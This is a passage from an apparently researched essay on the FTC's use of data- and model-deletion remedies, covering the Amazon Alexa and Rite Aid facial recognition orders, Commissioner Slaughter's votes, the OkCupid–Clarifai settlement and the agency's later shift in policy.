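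Other accounts were more precise. WilmerHale's *FTC Announces Enforcement Actions Against Amazon's Alexa and Ring Divisions* (2023) noted that the order stops Amazon from *subsequently* using the deleted data for models. EPIC's *FTC Announces $25 Million Fine Against Amazon for Kids Privacy Violations* (2023) also described a ban on use, not a duty to delete models. In a March 2024 speech, *Remarks of Chair Lina M. Khan*, Khan cited Alexa for the principle that a company can't keep data forever in case it proves useful for AI. On model deletion, she cited Ring, Rite Aid and several other cases, but not Alexa.

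### Slaughter's vote and the statement she joined

Slaughter joined a 4-0 vote on 28 March 2023 to refer the Alexa complaint to the Justice Department. As with WW, the announcement records a vote on the complaint and does not mention the order. The omission matters more here because Amazon's representatives signed the settlement on 24 May, eight weeks after the vote. The commissioners may have seen draft terms, but Slaughter's vote is not good evidence that she approved the sentence protecting Amazon's existing models.

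Wilson, the only Republican then on the Commission, supported the case on narrower grounds. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson* (2023), she wrote that her support rested "primarily on the alleged COPPA violations". She did not explain her reservations about the other three counts, which relied on Section 5. She left the agency before the case became public.

In May, between the vote and the announcement, Slaughter spoke about children's and teenagers' data at the Privacy + Security Forum. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Meta and Epic Cases Show FTC Toughening Its Children's Privacy Enforcement*, she discussed two other cases. One was the $520 million action against Epic Games, which had to change the default settings in its game Fortnite. The other was the FTC's proposal to reopen its 2020 settlement with Facebook and forbid the company to profit from the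 data of anyone under 18. Like her argument for model deletion, the Facebook proposal targets what a company earns from data as well as the data themselves.

When the FTC announced the Alexa settlement on 31 May, Bedoya published a statement, which Khan and Slaughter joined. Its best-known line is "machine learning is no excuse to break the law". In the passage that Meyer quotes, the three commissioners say a company may not ignore a legal limit on keeping data because the data would improve its algorithms. They tell companies that they must collect and retain training data lawfully.

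Bedoya wrote the statement, so it shows what Slaughter endorsed, but not how she would have put it. It goes further than her 2021 article, which assumed that a company had *collected* the data illegally. If unlawful retention is just as bad, then by her reasoning any model Amazon trained on transcripts it should have deleted is an unlawful gain, and the order let Amazon keep it. The passages that Meyer and EPIC quote are a warning to other companies and do not address the models Amazon already had.

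Slaughter probably did vote for model deletion in Ring, the other Amazon case. The FTC reported a 3–0 vote without naming the commissioners, but only Khan, Bedoya and Slaughter remained after Wilson left.

The Alexa statement had more influence on the rules about keeping data than on model deletion. In December 2023 the Commission proposed changes to the COPPA rule, one of which would explicitly bar companies from keeping children's information forever. Bedoya (2023), in *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya*, called that protection critical when machine learning needs ever more training data, and cited the Alexa statement in support.

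## What did the Rite Aid order add, and what has become of the remedy?

The FTC mainly charged Rite Aid with using facial recognition unfairly, not with obtaining data by deception. The order still required the pharmacy chain to delete shoppers' photos and any models derived from them, and to tell other companies that had received the photos to do the same. But Rite Aid used software from outside vendors and may have had no model of its own. In March 2026, a year after Slaughter's removal, the FTC settled a case over dating-app photos given to a facial recognition company. That case fits her argument for the remedy much better than Rite Aid's does, but the FTC did not demand deletion.

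### The watchlist

The FTC (2023) said in a complaint filed on 19 December that Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. Two vendors supplied the software and ran it for Rite Aid. Rite Aid built a watchlist of at least tens of thousands of people, using pictures from security cameras, employees' phones and sometimes driver's licences. It trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible" and generally kept the pictures indefinitely.

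Cameras photographed everyone who came in. The software compared each face with the watchlist and scored how likely each pair of pictures was to show the same person. If the score passed a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen with its vendors, employees got an alert on their phones. The alert usually showed both pictures but not the score, so employees couldn't tell a strong match from a doubtful one. For most people on the list, employees were told to approach them, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused.

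Many of the pictures were blurry or badly lit, or showed someone looking away from the camera. Employees recorded thousands of false matches between December 2019 and July 2020, even though they recorded no outcome for about two thirds of all alerts. One picture, which a Bronx store added in May 2020, had set off more than 1,000 alerts by July, more than 99 percent of them from stores in or near Los Angeles.

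Employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. In another case, they called the police about a Black woman after the software matched her with a picture that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair".

The FTC said in its press release that false matches were more likely in stores in plurality-Black and plurality-Asian communities than in plurality-White ones. The complaint supports this indirectly. Alerts in those communities were more likely to have low scores, and alerts with low scores were more likely to be wrong. Rite Aid had never tracked its error rate, so the FTC probably had no direct count of false matches.

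Rite Aid's choice of stores added to the disparity. About 80 percent of its stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but only about 40 percent of the stores with facial recognition were in such areas.

Rite Aid disagreed with the facial recognition allegations, according to Zboraj's *Rite Aid Banned From Using Facial Recognition as Part of FTC Settlement*. The company settled without admitting or denying them.

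### The charge of unfair use

A practice is unfair under Section 5 if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh that injury. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid's customers were injured when employees acted on bad matches. Some had to leave without their medicines, and others faced searches or accusations in front of their children or employers. Customers could hardly have avoided the system, since Rite Aid didn't tell them about it and told employees to keep it secret.

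In its complaint, the FTC blames these injuries on poor testing, training and supervision. Rite Aid did not ask its first vendor whether anyone had tested the software for accuracy, although the vendor's contract disclaimed any responsibility for misidentification. When it changed vendors, it again sought no test results. An internal presentation in favor of expanding the program listed only one risk, the reaction of the media and customers.

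The law firm Morrison Foerster called the Rite Aid case the first Section 5 action based on alleged algorithmic bias and counted model deletion among its "steep proposed penalties" (*The FTC Brings Algorithmic Bias into Sharp Focus*).

The FTC also charged Rite Aid with violating a 2010 order on data security, mainly by failing to check how its service providers protected personal information. A company that violates an FTC order can face fines, but the agency announced none. Rite Aid had filed for bankruptcy two months before the complaint.

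Slaughter's 2021 argument was about how companies obtain data, so it doesn't fit the main charge well. The search of the girl would have been just as harmful if Rite Aid had obtained every picture on its watchlist properly.

Like the earlier orders, the deletion clause nevertheless depends on where a model's data came from. It covers any model derived from the shoppers' photos, so it covers the vendors' matching software, which produced the false matches, only if the vendors had developed it at least partly with those photos.

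### What Rite Aid had to delete

The FTC filed the settlement in federal court in December 2023. On 5 March 2024 it issued the terms as its own *Decision and Order*, which replaced the 2010 order. Provision II contains two duties to delete, with separate deadlines.

Rite Aid had 45 days to destroy all photos and videos of consumers that it had used or collected in operating facial recognition. It also had to destroy any data, models or algorithms derived from them "in whole or in part", and to confirm this in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. This covered pictures of people who had walked past a camera as well as those on the watchlist. Rite Aid could keep only material that the law forbade it to delete.

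Rite Aid had 60 days to deal with copies held by others. It had to:

- Identify every third party, other than government entities, that had received the photos and videos or anything derived from them.
- Send each one the complaint and the order, with a notice that the FTC alleged Rite Aid had used the material unfairly.
- Instruct each one to delete the photos and videos and any models derived from them, and demand written confirmation.
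- Send the FTC copies of the instructions, and forward any replies within ten days of receiving them.

Without the second duty, Rite Aid could have deleted its own copies while its vendors kept theirs. But an instruction from a former customer is weaker than a government order. If a vendor ignored the letter, Rite Aid would still have complied by sending it and reporting that it got no reply. Provision II also binds Rite Aid's agents and anyone acting together with it who knows of the order, so the FTC might have argued that it covered the vendors directly. That argument would be harder to make about a vendor that no longer worked for Rite Aid, and if it failed, the FTC would have had to bring a separate case.

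The letter still put some pressure on vendors, because they knew the FTC would see their replies. The public could not add to that pressure because the FTC did not name the vendors, as EPIC noted in *FTC Targets Rite Aid’s Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium*.

The exception for government entities leaves another gap. If a store had given the police a photo of someone the software had wrongly matched with a shoplifter, Rite Aid did not have to ask them to delete it.

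It is also unclear whether anyone had trained a model on the photos. The complaint does not allege it, and facial recognition doesn't require it. A developer usually trains the software once, on a large collection of other people's faces, to compute face embeddings like those Everalbum had to delete. A shop that adds a suspect to its watchlist only stores one more embedding for comparison, so Rite Aid could have added tens of thousands of people without changing its vendors' models. A vendor might separately have used the photos to improve its product, and the clause would then apply to that product, but only through the letter.

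Rite Aid certainly had the watchlist. It had to delete the photos and also the embeddings, which were data derived from them. Deletion was worthwhile even if no model existed, because the people on the list could no longer set off an alert in a future system, and a bankrupt company could not sell their pictures along with its other assets.

The FTC had to rely largely on Rite Aid's sworn statement that it had done all this. It could demand documents and interview employees, but the order did not provide for an outside inspection of the deletion or a publishable version of the statement. The order was much stricter about data security. Rite Aid had to hire an independent assessor every two years, whose findings could not rest primarily on assertions by management, and it had to prepare a version of the first assessment that the FTC could publish.

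### The ban and the monitoring program

Provision I of the order banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security or surveillance in its stores, or on any online retail platform, for five years. Deletion alone would have let the company immediately buy another system and start a new watchlist. The ban applied to any vendor's software, whatever photos the vendor had trained it on.

The order also set conditions for biometric surveillance. They applied immediately to systems such as voice or gait recognition, and to facial recognition once the ban ended. Before using a system, Rite Aid had to assess its risks in writing and test it under realistic conditions on people who had consented. The tests had to measure whether errors varied by race, sex, age or disability. Rite Aid could not use a system without reliable scientific evidence that its results were likely to be accurate, and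 had to stop using one if it could not promptly eliminate a risk of substantial harm.

These conditions closely match the failures described in the complaint. The deletion clause required Rite Aid to destroy the Bronx picture, but a new picture could have caused the same trouble in a new system. The monitoring program would have required Rite Aid to review its watchlist at least monthly and remove any picture associated with two or more false matches. The Bronx picture would have lasted weeks at most if employees had recorded the false matches, as the program also required.

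Rite Aid also had to notify most people when it put them on a watchlist or acted against them because of an alert. If someone complained, it had to confirm receipt within seven days and give its findings within another thirty days.

The ban and the monitoring program did more on paper than model deletion to prevent a repeat, but they may have changed little in practice. Rite Aid had stopped using facial recognition in 2020, so the ban did not end any existing use. The company went bankrupt again in May 2025 and closed its last stores that October, about nineteen months into the five-year ban. The deletion of the photos was the part of the order that required Rite Aid to act immediately.

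Rite Aid's first full compliance report was due on 5 March 2025. It had to describe in detail whether and how the company was following each provision, so it should show what Rite Aid deleted and whether that included any model.

### Slaughter's vote

Slaughter's approval of the deletion clause is better documented in Rite Aid than in WW or Alexa. The FTC reported a 3–0 vote to authorize both the complaint and the proposed order, whereas the earlier announcements mentioned a vote only on the complaint. She is one of the three commissioners named on the final order.

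Slaughter's reasons are less clear. Only Bedoya issued a statement, and the announcement does not record that she or Khan joined it, though both had joined his statement on Alexa. She accepted model deletion in a case about harmful use, but her vote does not show whether she thought her argument about ill-gotten data covered it. She may have supported the order mainly for the ban.

Unlike WW and Alexa, the case had no Republican support, because the Commission then had no Republican members.

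### The OkCupid photos

The best test of the remedy since Slaughter's removal is a case that began in 2014, when Matthew Zeiler, the founder of the facial recognition company Clarifai, emailed a co-founder of the dating site OkCupid that the site must have a huge amount of useful data. Some OkCupid executives were investors in Clarifai at the time, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026).

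The FTC alleged that OkCupid gave Clarifai access to nearly three million user photos, along with location and other information, without contractual limits on how Clarifai could use them. OkCupid had promised in its privacy policy not to share personal information with a company like Clarifai unless it first told users and let them opt out. The FTC also accused OkCupid and its affiliate Match of concealing the transfer for years and trying to obstruct the investigation.

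This is close to the situation Slaughter described in 2021. A company deceived people about their photos, and the photos went into facial recognition models. The legal theory was not new. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) points out that the FTC has warned companies for decades against sharing personal information in ways that contradict their privacy policies.

The Commission approved the settlement 2–0 and filed it on 30 March 2026. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) forbids OkCupid and Match from misrepresenting how they handle personal information, and requires them to keep records and report on compliance. It does not require anyone to delete photos or models, or require OkCupid to ask Clarifai to do so. The companies paid no fine, because the FTC has no power to impose one for this kind of violation.

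A clause like Everalbum's would have achieved little, since Clarifai had trained the models and the FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing. But the Rite Aid order already had a clause for data held by third parties. The FTC could have required OkCupid to send Clarifai the complaint, instruct it to delete the photos and any models derived from them, and pass on Clarifai's reply.

Clarifai deleted them anyway. On 7 April it certified to the FTC that it had deleted the data, according to a document that Reuters saw. On 16 April it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, that it had also deleted any models trained on the data. Trahan called this a step in the right direction but said the FTC should never have "settled for less in the first place". An FTC spokesperson called the matter "a completely baseless issue manufactured by Democrats".

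The outcome was therefore much the same as a Rite Aid clause might have produced, but it depended on Clarifai's cooperation. If Clarifai had refused, the FTC could not have used the settlement to compel it. Clarifai did not answer Reuters' questions about how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them. It had received the photos about twelve years earlier, and it kept whatever it had earned from the models. If it had long since replaced them, it gave up very little by deleting them.

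### The change in policy

On the day of the OkCupid settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador told a conference that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures". In *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, Hughes and Whitford (2026) took this as a sign that the agency might drop such remedies, though Meador did not rule them out.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the FTC to review its existing orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". In December 2025 the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. According to *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026), the agency decided that it could not treat a tool as unlawful merely because customers might misuse it.

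That reasoning doesn't undermine the Rite Aid case, in which the company itself used the tool and people were hurt. The review also can't do much about past model deletion, since canceling the order against Everalbum would not give the company its old models back. The review is a greater threat to continuing duties like Rite Aid's monitoring program.

DiResta also describes the AI cases the FTC has pursued under its current leadership. The remedies are payments, bans on selling business opportunities and bans on false claims, and none is model deletion. This is weak evidence that the agency has abandoned model deletion, because the cases gave it little reason to order it. One company exaggerated how well its software could detect AI-written text. An advertising service claimed to listen to people's conversations through their devices but, according to the FTC, only resold email lists. It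 had no recordings, so there was no model trained on them to delete.

A settlement with TikTok in August 2026 is more relevant because, like WW, it was a COPPA case that the FTC had referred to the Justice Department. TikTok and its affiliates agreed to pay $400 million, more than 260 times what WW paid. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures $400M Settlement with TikTok and ByteDance* (2026) does not mention any duty to delete children's data or models trained on it. The announcement may omit important terms, as the FTC's release on Alexa did. But it emphasizes the money and changes TikTok had already made, whereas Khan highlighted the destruction of algorithms when she announced the WW settlement.

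More cases may follow. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said the agency was poised for a surge in privacy enforcement in the second half of 2026, according to MLex's *Ferguson says FTC poised for jump in US privacy enforcement* (2026).
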